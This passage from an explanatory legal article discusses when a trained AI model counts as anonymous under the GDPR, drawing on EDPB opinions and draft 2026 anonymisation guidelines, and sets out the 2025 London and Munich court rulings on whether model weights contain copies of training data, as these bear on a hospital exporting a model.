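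To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions for every person in the training data:

- The likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

The assessment covers all the means reasonably likely to be used by the model's owner or anyone else, including people who get hold of the model without permission. An output filter may help with the second condition but does not help with the first.

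The EDPB accepts that an authority may expect less testing of an internal model that only employees can use than of one that anybody can download. Local hosting therefore makes the conditions easier to meet, but it doesn't exempt the model from them. The tests listed in the opinion include membership inference, reconstruction and exfiltration. Passing them is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tried. The owner also has to document the tests. If an authority can't confirm from the records that the protection works, it can find that the owner has breached the GDPR's accountability rule.

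The X-ray model in the audit example would clearly fail. Some models fail because of what they are designed to do, such as the opinion's example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice. A published LoRA that draws a private person's face would probably fail for the same reason. The hospital may still export a model that fails, but it has to treat the file as personal data, have a legal basis for sharing it, and meet the stricter rules for health data.

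### Newer guidance on who receives the data

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which cover data in general. They follow the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. By that reasoning, a model could be personal data for the hospital that trained it and anonymous for a research institute that has no realistic way to identify the patients.

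The draft limits how far this argument applies to an exported model. If the institute works on the hospital's instructions, the hospital's ability to identify patients counts. If the institute is likely to pass the file to someone who may be able to identify them, the data is personal for the institute too. The people to consider can include rogue employees and criminals, and the EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify patients. A contract that forbids extraction can support technical protection but can't replace it. The draft also recommends repeating the assessment over time, which helps less once the file has left the hospital.

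The public consultation on the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version will replace guidance from 2014, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026) reported that EU institutions were still negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package that could change core concepts of the GDPR. A hospital planning an export should check the current status of both the guidelines and the Omnibus.

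### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich disagreed on whether a model's weights contain copies of its training material. Both were copyright cases, and the Munich case concerned text.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The court still had to decide whether bringing the finished model into the country meant importing an "infringing copy". The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she ruled on 4 November that Stable Diffusion was not one because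 it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. OpenAI's chatbot had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that their weights therefore contained copies, even though the weights were numbers instead of readable text.

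The London finding is hard to reconcile with the near-copies that researchers have extracted from Stable Diffusion. But Getty's argument didn't depend on showing that particular photographs were still in the weights. Getty argued that something can be an "infringing copy" even if no actual copy was made (Tobitt, 2025). The Munich court saw the reproduced lyrics. If another court applied the Munich court's reasoning to pictures, an image that someone could extract with a simple prompt would probably count as a copy in the weights.

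The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. The appeal is about the meaning of "infringing copy", so it may not settle what the weights retain. The Munich judgment came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal when issued.

A hospital can't rely on the London ruling to show that its model is anonymous. Under data protection law, that depends on how likely it is that someone could obtain a patient's data from the model, whether or not the weights count as a copy under copyright law.
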